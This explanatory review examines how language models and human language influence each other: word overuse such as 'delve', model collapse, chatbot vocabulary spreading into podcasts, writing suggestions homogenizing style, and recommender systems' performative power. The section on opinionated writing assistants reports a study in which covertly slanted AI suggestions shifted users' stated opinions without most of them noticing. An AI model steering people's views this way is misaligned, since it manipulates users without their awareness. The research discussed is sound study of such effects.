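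The two versions also differ in other kinds of training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether raters prefer such words. They recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. Raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. The preference was small even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed as much as possible. They also discarded nearly half of the possible ratings, mostly because participants had failed attention checks. The result is evidence that human feedback contributes to the overuse, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers excluded "delve", the most notorious example. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had found signs that raters treat it differently from other overused words.

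In other comparisons, too, much of the difference from human writing begins with the later training. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate, and Llama models without that training wrote more like humans than the tuned versions did. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news with a narrower range of words and sentence structures than either journalists or older models.

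Some of the ways models depart from human writing go beyond choosing different synonyms. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked to make minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Removing half the uses of "I" and "we" from an essay may also remove the personal experience that supported its argument.

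### When generated text becomes training data

People post generated text online, and developers collect some of it to train later models. This is a feedback loop even if no reader changes how she writes.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the danger widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of models on the output of earlier ones and found that quality degraded, which they called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the 2024 study used OPT-125m, a very small model, for its language experiment. It also reports that the study identified three sources of the errors that each generation passes to the next: a finite sample misses rare events, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model available.

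*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated text accumulated alongside the original human text instead of replacing it. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on this growing mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that the public debate has oversimplified the threat.

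Hardt gives a formula for the effect of mixing. Each round of training data contains a share λ of text from the latest model, and the rest is fresh human text. (This λ is a share of data, not the weight that writers give a model's style.) With unlimited data and perfect training, each new model matches the mixture it learned from, so

gap from human text after the round = λ × gap before it.

For example, suppose a model uses a word 7 times per 100,000 words and people use it once, a gap of 6. If half of the training data is generated, the gap falls to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75 with each round of training. If 90% is generated, the gap falls to 5.4, then 4.9, and takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size. Even a small share of human text in each round eventually brings the model's usage close to people's. If all the data is generated, the gap stays at 6, as with the accurate sampler.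 The formula assumes that the errors that caused the degradation in the 2024 experiments don't occur.

Keeping all the old generated text slows the correction considerably. Hardt shows that if developers add fixed amounts of human and generated text to a growing pool each round, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−f), where f is the human share of each addition. A tenfold reduction therefore takes on the order of 100 rounds when half of each addition is human text, and around ten billion when a tenth is. This is compatible with the more hopeful experiments, because their pools began with human text and so had little to correct.

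A model does not need to learn directly from human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model that learns only from another model's text can avoid collapse if the other model draws only on stable sources.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters on generated text for ten generations, restarting from the original model each time. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A measure of how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The measure stayed high when they kept only the 70% of passages that best conveyed their content to another model, but not when they kept a random 70%.

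Their software generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, which favoured common forms in every generation, apart from any effect of chance. Some of the loss may therefore come from this sampling method rather than from reusing generated text itself.

### When human usage moves too

Hardt's formula treats human text as a fixed anchor, but if people pick up a chatbot's habits, the new human text that developers collect already contains some of them. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours became more common in podcasts, and argues that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor.

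In a second illustration, also with invented rates, people use a word once per 100,000 words and the model uses it 7 times. In each round, people move 10% of the way towards the model's rate, while retraining moves the model 50% of the way towards people's rate.

| Uses per 100,000 words | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.6 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 2 |
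| Model | 7 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.32 | 2 |

If people's rate had stayed fixed at 1, the model would have returned to 1. Instead, both settle at 2, even though the model closes five times as much of the gap each round as people do. That value is the average of the two starting rates, each weighted by the fraction of the gap the other side closes per round: (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 7) / 0.6 = 2. If people closed only 1% of the gap each round, both would settle at about 1.1.

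At the end the model is performatively stable, and without a record of the earlier rate, no one could tell that people now use the word twice as often.

The doubling lasts because nothing in this example pulls people back to their old usage. In the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, writers keep a fixed preferred style. If everyone's preferred rate is once per 100,000 words, both the writers and the retrained model eventually return to it unless the writers conform completely. Adults who learned to write before chatbots may have such a preference. Someone who learns to write partly from chatbots may acquire a different one, which would change the rate to which usage returns. Developers could rely on archives from before chatbots, which can't change, but those archives contain no new words or recent events.

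Preferences can shift along with usage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose one of several outputs and are more likely to pick those closer to their tastes. The next generative model trains on the picks, and users' tastes then drift towards its typical output.

Repeatedly training models on the texts users pick can turn a slight preference into a large change. Suppose a tenth of texts contain a certain word, users see two texts at a time, and when only one contains the word they pick that text 52.4% of the time, the figure from the experiment with abstracts. If the next model trains only on the picks, the word appears in 10.4% of its texts. After about 46 rounds it appears in half of them, even if users' preference for the word stays the same.

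*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that this process can converge on what people like best if their tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues prove that when tastes drift, almost any kind of output can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage. The model ends up producing only that kind, and users come to prefer it. Their apparent satisfaction at the end is therefore poor evidence that the model's output matches what they wanted at the start.

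Mixing enough reference data, such as a fixed collection of human text, into the training data leads to the same end state from any starting point. The sensitivity bound in Wei and colleagues' proof guarantees this only when generated text makes up less than a sixth of the training data, although the process may also settle at higher shares. The end state need not match the reference data, because users' choices still skew the generated part. Wei and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that chooses both the reference collection and its share of the training data to preserve a required amount of variety at the lowest cost. They tested it on image generators and, using news stories, on GPT-2, an early language model.

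## Have chatbots changed how people speak and write?

Scientific writing changed abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but scientists' own language may not have changed with it. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. They found hundreds, mainly verbs and adjectives that language models favour. They estimate that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. But a scientist who pastes in a paragraph polished by a model may never use words like "delve" when she speaks or writes without one.

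Unscripted conversation is a better place to look for a change in people's own language, because speakers have to come up with the words themselves.

### "Delve" in podcasts

In 2026, Yakura and colleagues greatly expanded their earlier work on podcasts, producing the largest study of this kind. They began with 1.4 million English-language episodes published since 2017 and kept only those with a real exchange between at least two speakers. Two hosts can still read from a script, so three listeners rated 399 episodes by how often the speakers hesitated, corrected themselves or said "um". A program trained on these ratings picked out spontaneous speech with about 90% accuracy. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. Some scripted episodes must have slipped through, and if their hosts had begun writing scripts with ChatGPT, those episodes could account for part of any rise.

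To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers asked three GPT models to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts. For each word, they divided the odds that an abstract contained it after the edit by the odds before. The logarithm of that ratio is the word's "GPT score". "Delve" had the highest score. In one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of its appearing by about 380. If one abstract in 1,000 had contained the word before, about 276 in 1,000 would contain it afterwards.

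The researchers also needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They again used a synthetic control, this time a weighted mix of words instead of cities. For each word, they chose the 100 others whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before the release. They excluded any word that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, as well as the 20 words closest in meaning, whose use might rise or fall when the word's own use changed. In science and technology podcasts, the best match for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", plus small amounts of several others. These words are unrelated to "delve" in meaning, but the mix had closely tracked its use for six years.

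Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the mix (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The table compares this with other kinds of podcast and with a later period. Each p-value is roughly the chance of finding a gap that large for a word that ChatGPT doesn't favour.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
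|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (p = 0.01) | −15% (p = 0.25) |
| Education | +32% (p = 0.06) | −11% (p = 0.49) |
| Business | +31% (p = 0.04) | −30% (p = 0.07) |
| Sports | −7% (p = 0.66) | −38% (p = 0.21) |
| Broad sample across categories | +9% (p = 0.22) | −35% (p = 0.05) |

The early rise is clear only among people who talk about science, technology or business for an audience. In the broad sample it could easily be due to chance, and there is no sign of it in sports podcasts. All the recordings are in English, and podcast hosts are not typical speakers, so the 44% shouldn't be generalised to the public.

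### Was the word already on its way up?

ChatGPT was trained on human text, so it might have reproduced a trend in word use that was spreading anyway. The synthetic control partly addresses this concern because it tracks the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues also ran two placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where ChatGPT should have had no effect.

In one test, the researchers treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the word being studied and built a control for it from the others. Relative to how well the control had fitted before the release, none of these words departed from its control afterwards as sharply as "delve" did. This result gives the p-value of 0.01, since one in 101 is the lowest value the test can produce. When the researchers varied how they chose and weighted the comparison words, the p-value ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. The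 0.09 came from a version with only ten comparison words, where the lowest possible value was one in eleven.

The other test used the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, a group that also includes "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Relative to their controls, use of these words grew on average about 7% a year faster after the release than before it. The researchers then repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. On average, growth barely changed around those dates, and it never sped up as much as it did around the real one. A fashion that had been building for years would have shown up at some of the earlier dates, but the test can't rule out one that happened to start in late 2022.

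The pattern across words makes a coincidence less likely. Of the 36 words, 28 rose after the release and eight fell. Thirteen of the rises, but only two of the falls, were large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The effect was weaker for words ranked lower by GPT score, and it remained when "delve" was removed from the analysis. On a simpler before-and-after measure, use of "delve" rose by about 50% with or without the ten channels that used it most, so a few hosts did not produce the rise.

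I expect changes in subject matter explain the rise of some of the other words, though. Technology podcasts spent much of 2023 discussing new AI products, and "innovative" and "groundbreaking" are natural words for describing them. The researchers found that "gpu" and "python" rose in the same period for this sort of reason, although ChatGPT doesn't use either word unusually often. This explanation is harder to apply to "meticulous" or "delve".

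ChatGPT may have affected the comparison words too. If it made people say "convey" more often, the control is too high and the estimate for "delve" is too low. If it made them say "convey" less often, the estimate is too high.

### Smaller studies of speech

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release, using 22.1 million words split about evenly between the two periods. They found a moderate but statistically significant increase in words associated with AI, and no consistent change in synonyms of those words. If the podcasts had moved to subjects that call for such vocabulary, the synonyms would probably have increased too.

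This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a comparison of two periods can't distinguish a jump at the release from a rise that began years earlier. The words are also rare in speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* tracked 34 of them, and some never came up. A word that people say once per million words would appear about 11 times in each half of the recordings, and an increase from 11 to 16 could easily be luck. The researchers therefore averaged the change across all the words, which makes the overall result more reliable but not the result for any one word. They leave open whether AI caused the shift. Their recordings also come from similar English-language podcasts to those behind the larger study's strongest result, so the two findings are not fully independent.

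*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine-learning conferences. It tracked eight words that earlier research had linked to ChatGPT, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". The words became more common in abstracts and, to a lesser extent, in talks. Both increases were well outside the usual range for groups of equally common words. However, programs meant to detect AI-generated text showed no significant difference between before and after ChatGPT.

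A conference talk is a poor sample of spontaneous speech. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have used a language model to prepare their talks or slides. Even a speaker who didn't would tend to repeat phrases from the paper she was presenting, and a model may have edited that paper. Yakura and colleagues also found a rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but those talks have the same problem, so the researchers treat them as a supplement to the podcasts.

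### A guessing game with a chatbot

These recordings don't show how a speaker picked up a word. She might have talked to ChatGPT, read an article that it helped to write, or heard a colleague say "delve". In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether speakers pick up words directly from ChatGPT.

Each participant saw six pictures and questioned a chatbot to work out which one it had been shown. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", "repair" or "fix", and "fractured" or "cracked". They chose the word from each pair at random for each participant. After each of twelve rounds, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

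During the game, participants used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present. The figures were now 58% and 23%, so about four-fifths of the gap remained. When the researchers then showed them both words and asked which they preferred, participants chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

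Only 15 of the 496 people (3%) had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Random assignment also rules out existing fashions as an explanation, because people who saw "mug" and people who saw "cup" had the same habits, on average, to begin with.

The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, because it took place in one session. Participants also described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have kept "mug" because it had worked in the game, and gone back to "cup" at home. The game involved several uses of an everyday word within a few minutes, while a ChatGPT user might come across "delve" now and then over months. About nine in ten participants spoke English as their first language, and people still learning it could respond more or less strongly.

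Yakura and colleagues note that people pick up words from one another in conversation about as much as they do from chatbots, so talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to have an unusual effect. But friends and co-workers use different vocabularies, whereas for about 18 months most chatbot users talked to a single model, GPT-3.5. To illustrate this, the researchers simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours and added one source that never changes its word. When the source was linked to many speakers, the word spread even to people who had no contact with it. An ordinary speaker who also never changed words, but had only the usual handful of links, had much less effect.

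The effect also did not depend on the chatbot predicting people's words well. It said "mug" because the researchers had told it to, and participants copied the word without knowing how likely it had been. The same is true of "delve", which GPT-3.5 used far more often than human writers did.

### How "delve" became an embarrassment

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By the winter of 2025–26 it was below its synthetic control in all five groups of podcasts. By then journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI-written text, and speakers may have begun to avoid it.

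The models also changed. GPT-3.5-turbo raised the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract by a factor of about 380, GPT-4-turbo by 100, and GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, by 40. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the word less than the human authors had. *Opinion paper: generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, a discussion of how AI affects research on scientific publishing, describes the same reversal in scientific writing and likewise leaves open whether the cause was that people became aware of the word or that newer models used it less.

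A weaker influence from chatbots could return people to their old rate of using "delve", but it wouldn't take them far below it. Even GPT-5 could lower that rate only a little. In the abstracts, its odds of using the word were about 30% lower than the human authors', so a speaker who moved a tenth of the way towards its rate would say "delve" about 3% less. The broad sample fell 35% below its control. If that figure is anywhere near right, people must have been avoiding the word.

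It may not be right. The confidence interval runs from 7% to 57%, and in the other four groups the shortfall could be due to chance. The broad sample is also the one without a clear earlier rise, so these figures don't show the same speakers taking up the word and then dropping it. In science and technology podcasts, where the rise was clearest, usage has certainly fallen, but it may only have returned to normal. A synthetic control also becomes less reliable over time, and the mix of "arc", "dose" and "Mars" was by then serving as the comparison for "delve" more than three years after the release.

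"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that marked earlier models. None of the three became as notorious as "delve", so their persistence fits avoidance better than it fits the change of models, but three words are a small sample.

If speakers did avoid "delve", the chatbots' predictions had become self-negating. At first people copied the chatbots, which made the models' high probabilities for "delve" slightly less wrong. Once the word gave away AI writing, seeing it in chatbot text gave people a reason to avoid it, which made those probabilities more wrong. People could copy the word without any beliefs about the chatbot, judging by the 3% in the guessing game, but to avoid it they had to at least suspect where it came from. Avoidance is therefore closer to what Buck and Harel meant by a reaction to a prediction,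 although people were responding to the word's reputation and not to a forecast they had read.

A word that is famous as a sign of chatbot writing is a bad gauge of chatbots' influence. The fall in the use of "delve" would look the same whether chatbots had stopped affecting people's speech or were still affecting it through words that nobody was tracking. *Opinion paper* mentions that "is" and "are" are less common in AI-generated text and have been getting rarer in scientific abstracts, and few people would think to put these words back to sound human.

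### Predictions at the cursor

Phones and email programs were suggesting how to finish people's sentences long before ChatGPT. The writer sees each prediction just before she chooses the words it is about. Suppose a keyboard correctly guesses 30 of the next 100 words when the writer can't see its guesses, and 36 when she can. The model is the same, but its accuracy has risen by six percentage points because she took its suggestion six times when she would otherwise have written a different word.

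A 2020 study by Arnold and colleagues found that people wrote shorter and more predictable captions when they used predictive text suggestions. Predictive text systems usually offered a few words at a time. Language models can offer whole phrases, which gives them more opportunity to affect what the text is about.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a writing experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, a favourite festival and an admired public figure, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, and the other 53 wrote without suggestions.

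The suggestions favoured Western culture without any instruction to do so. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants accepted only about one suggestion in eight, but accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's.

The researchers scored the similarity of pairs of essays using a language model's numerical representation of their content and style. Average similarity between Indian and American writers' essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers would call small to medium. Most of the change seems to have been towards American writing. Indian essays written with suggestions became more like unassisted American ones (by 0.22 standard deviations), while American essays moved about half as far towards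 unassisted Indian ones (0.12).

A simple program correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions changed more than which foods and festivals people wrote about. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions removed about as many errors from American essays as from Indian ones. Part of the change was a loss of detail. Unassisted writers described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while those with suggestions were more likely to mention family gatherings and joy.

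Agarwal and colleagues had too few participants to tell whether the suggestions changed people's choices. Three essays that Indian participants wrote with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, and none written without suggestions did. The share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same in both groups, at 13.9% and 12.5%. The statistical test of similarity also treats 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations, although they all come from the same 118 people. This doesn't alter the estimated effect, but it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

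### Assistants that take sides

Writing assistants can also suggest opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 used an assistant that suggested arguments that social media is good, and 491 used one that suggested arguments that it is bad.

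Both assistants used GPT-3 with the same parameters. The researchers inserted a hidden request into the text the model was continuing, asking one assistant to explain why social media was good and the other why it was bad. The model then predicted the next words of a one-sided essay, and writers saw those words as suggestions for their own essays.

In the control group, 28% of sentences said that social media was good and 38% that it was bad. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good, and writers with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. (If these are ratios of odds, as is usual with the statistical model the researchers used, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%.)

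Participants were paid to complete the task, and some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. This seems to explain part of the result, because the effect was nearly twice as large among those who spent under 160 seconds on the post as among those who took four to six minutes. But the effect also appeared among the slower writers. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions.

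The assistants also shifted participants' own opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it the other way by 0.19. Both shifts are less than half the effect on the posts, which was about 0.5 standard deviations, so people had evidently written some things that they did not go on to endorse.

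Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30% did when it disagreed. Few guessed that the study was about the assistant's influence on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain their answers.

The control group had no assistant, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the slant from that of having suggestions. But the two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions by similar amounts, which suggestions alone would not do. More serious limits are that the experiment covered one topic, chosen because few people have entrenched views on it, and that the survey came shortly after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues don't know whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. They also deliberately made the slant strong, to find out what such a tool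 could do. An ordinary assistant has leanings of its own, but it isn't prompted before each sentence to argue for one side.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) later studied how suggestions affect people's views, using the same kind of opinionated assistant and the same topic. They interviewed 19 writers immediately after the task while replaying a recording of each writer's session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions tended to arrive before writers had worked out what they thought. Writers would stop to judge whether they agreed with a suggestion, and if they did, they continued from it. They felt in full control because they could always reject or edit the text.

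On this account, an assistant can influence a writer who rejects all its suggestions, by getting her to think about mental health when she would otherwise have written about keeping in touch with relatives. The logs are consistent with this, since writers who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to cover it, even after allowing for text they had accepted directly. But the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Someone who has begun a paragraph about teenagers and sleep will get suggestions about mental health, and she might have written about it anyway. Only assigning topics at random could separate these possibilities, and the researchers randomized the assistant's overall stance instead.

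### Is language becoming more uniform?

The evidence of uniformity is strongest for text that a model wrote or helped to write. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a 2026 study of conversations between people and AI, cites research showing that generated text varies less than human writing in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and that people who write with a model produce less varied content as a group. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, AI suggestions made essays more alike between the two countries and also within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States.

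However, GPT-4o generated about half the text of each of those essays. Two people who accept phrases from the same source will have similar essays even if their own sentences differ as much as before. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the writers themselves had changed, which would have required asking them for another essay with the suggestions turned off.

One of their results also shows that individual essays can become more varied while groups of writers become more alike. Without suggestions, Indian participants repeated words more often than Americans did. With suggestions, the Indian participants used a wider vocabulary, and the difference between the countries disappeared.

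*Opinion paper* reports that scientific abstracts have become more complex and more uniform in style, and that the added complexity comes mainly from authors who are not native speakers of English. Those authors may welcome this convergence if it removes non-native phrasing that counted against them with reviewers. But borrowing the model's style is risky, because readers who recognise words such as "delve" may take them as a sign of low skill or careless use of AI.

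There is much less evidence about the variety of unassisted language. The podcast studies counted particular words and didn't measure overall variety, which can even increase when a rare word becomes more common. Suppose speakers choose "explore" 98% of the time and "delve" 2%, so that two randomly chosen speakers would pick the same word 96.1% of the time. If "delve" rises by 44%, to 2.88%, they would pick the same word only 94.4% of the time. Variety would fall if the words ChatGPT favours displaced the alternatives, but there is no sign of that so far. Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT most avoids had not become rarer in podcasts.

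The number of different chatbots also matters. In the guessing game, people whose chatbot said "mug" became more like one another and less like people whose chatbot said "cup". When nearly everyone used GPT-3.5, they were effectively in one group. People now divide their time among models from several companies, which may favour different words. If so, the same copying could make each chatbot's users more like one another and less like the users of other chatbots.

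## How much of what people choose is caused by the recommendation?

Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon sees a hat listed beside them and clicks on it. The recommender system, the software that chose the hat, correctly predicted that it would interest her. But she may have been about to search for a hat, in which case the recommendation only saved her some typing, or she may not have thought of hats until she saw one. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, use this example to separate convenience clicks, which lead to a page the shopper would have found anyway, from causal clicks, which lead to a page she would not have visited without the recommendation.

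Both kinds of click make the system look accurate. A system optimised only for accuracy may favour convenience clicks, because people who would choose an item anyway are the easiest to predict. Suppose a music service can recommend a new album to one of two listeners. A devoted fan has a 90% chance of playing it with the recommendation and an 88% chance without it. A casual listener has a 30% chance with the recommendation and a 5% chance without it. A service that ranks listeners by predicted plays will pick the fan, although the recommendation would raise her chance by only 2 percentage points, compared with 25 for the casual listener.

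### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma and colleagues used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, about 30% of these people's visits to Amazon product pages came from clicks on recommendations. To estimate how many of these clicks the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products whose traffic jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady.

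The second condition matters because interest in related products often rises at the same time. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, some viewers may have looked for his older books too. If direct visits to a recommended product don't rise, the extra visitors probably had no prior interest in it, so the recommendation probably caused the extra clicks.

Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and one day it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, so recommendations cause a click on about 3% of visits. On a normal day, they cause only 3 of the 12 clicks. These figures are invented, but they match the study's overall estimates that recommendations cause a click on about 3% of visits and cause at most a quarter of the clicks they ordinarily get. If the same fraction held for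 all of Amazon's recommendations, they would cause about 8% of page views. In an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views per user by a similar amount, 5–9%.

The researchers consider a quarter an upper bound, partly because shoppers would search harder if recommendations disappeared from the whole site. But the calculation assumes that people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations as other shoppers do. If people who come for one publicised product browse less, the true share could be higher. E-books and popular products were also over-represented, and the study covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which Amazon did not tailor to individual visitors. *Split-door criterion* (2016) extends the approach beyond surges by using a statistical test to find data in which traffic to one product varied independently of direct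 traffic to a product recommended on its page.

A company can get more direct evidence by randomly withholding some of its recommendations. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used records of this kind from Spotify to train a model that makes two predictions: whether a listener will play an item if Spotify recommends it, and whether she will play it anyway. Their policy recommends the item only if the first chance is high and the second is low. (They could not simply subtract one chance from the other, because Spotify counts plays over minutes or hours after a recommendation but over two days when it withholds one.)

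In a two-week test on millions of users, the policy showed 7.1% fewer recommendations than the same model using only the first prediction. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.86% to a rise of 0.21%).

The researchers, who all worked at Spotify at the time, conclude that about 93% of the recommendations were already reaching people who would not otherwise have found the content, but the test doesn't establish this. Many of those recommendations presumably led to no play and so caused nothing. The researchers also chose the cut-offs partly to meet a target for how many recommendations to remove, so a stricter rule might have removed more without a detectable loss.

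### Performative power

These studies estimate what existing recommendations cause. A regulator may also want to know how much a firm could change people's behaviour if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. An investigator first chooses a group of N people, the behaviour of interest, and a set F of algorithms that the firm could deploy. Then

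P = max over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what she would do under the alternative f, and dist measures how different the two are. E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all N people.

Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of cooking videos a day. Under one alternative algorithm they would watch 5, 20 and 40 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes. Under another they would watch 0, 10 and 15 minutes, an average change of about 12 minutes. If these are the platform's only alternatives, its performative power over cooking videos is the larger of these averages, about 12 minutes a day. For a traffic service, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, performative power would measure how much changes in its published forecasts could shift traffic.

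The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the firm's predictions, but performative power does limit how much the firm can improve that accuracy by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that when performative power is low, a firm that simply fits its model to existing data gets close to the lowest error it could achieve after deployment. In a simplified market, they find that power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions, and that it can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. They also distinguish power from harm, since a firm might use its power to steer people towards things that are good for them.

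Nobody outside a firm can test every algorithm it might use, but the effect of any one change gives a minimum for performative power, which is the largest effect the firm could have. One simple change is to swap the first two items on everyone's page. The causal effect of position is the resulting change in the share of people who choose the item that used to be first. If 40% of people choose it when it is first and 25% when it is second, performative power over that choice is at least 0.15.

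The share of people whose choice depends on the recommendation is probably higher than the average effect of one swap, because other changes to the recommendation could have larger effects and because opposite reactions cancel out in an average. If a swap stops 30 people in 100 from choosing an item and leads 10 others to choose it, the share choosing it falls by only 20 points, although 40 people acted differently. This argument assumes that one person's recommendations don't affect another person's choices.

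Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier study of search advertisements, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display. That is about one extra click per 200 displays, or 21% more clicks than advertisements in the second slot usually got.

### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured, without Google's help, how many clicks such changes can redirect.

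The researchers built a browser extension, which 85 people installed. Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds, then showed it in one of seven arrangements picked at random. One arrangement was Google's own. The others swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement again. Over five months the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, about 99% of them on Google.

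People clicked Google's top-ranked result 43% of the time when it was shown first and 24% of the time when it was shown second.

| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on Google's first result |
|---|---|
| Result moved down one place | 44% |
| Result moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added and result moved down one place | 53% |
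| Advertisements and shopping box added and result moved down one place | 66% |

The extension could hide boxes and advertisements but not create them, so "added" compares Google's normal page with one where the extension had hidden them. The last four rows cover only searches where Google showed a shopping box. These made up 3.2% of the data, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread across the seven arrangements, so the figures are much less certain than those for the simple swaps.

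Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate what this could mean for a price-comparison site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. Suppose also that moving the site down and adding boxes and advertisements reduces those clicks by 53%, which is lower than the 66% in the table to allow for a smaller effect on the second result. Google can then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

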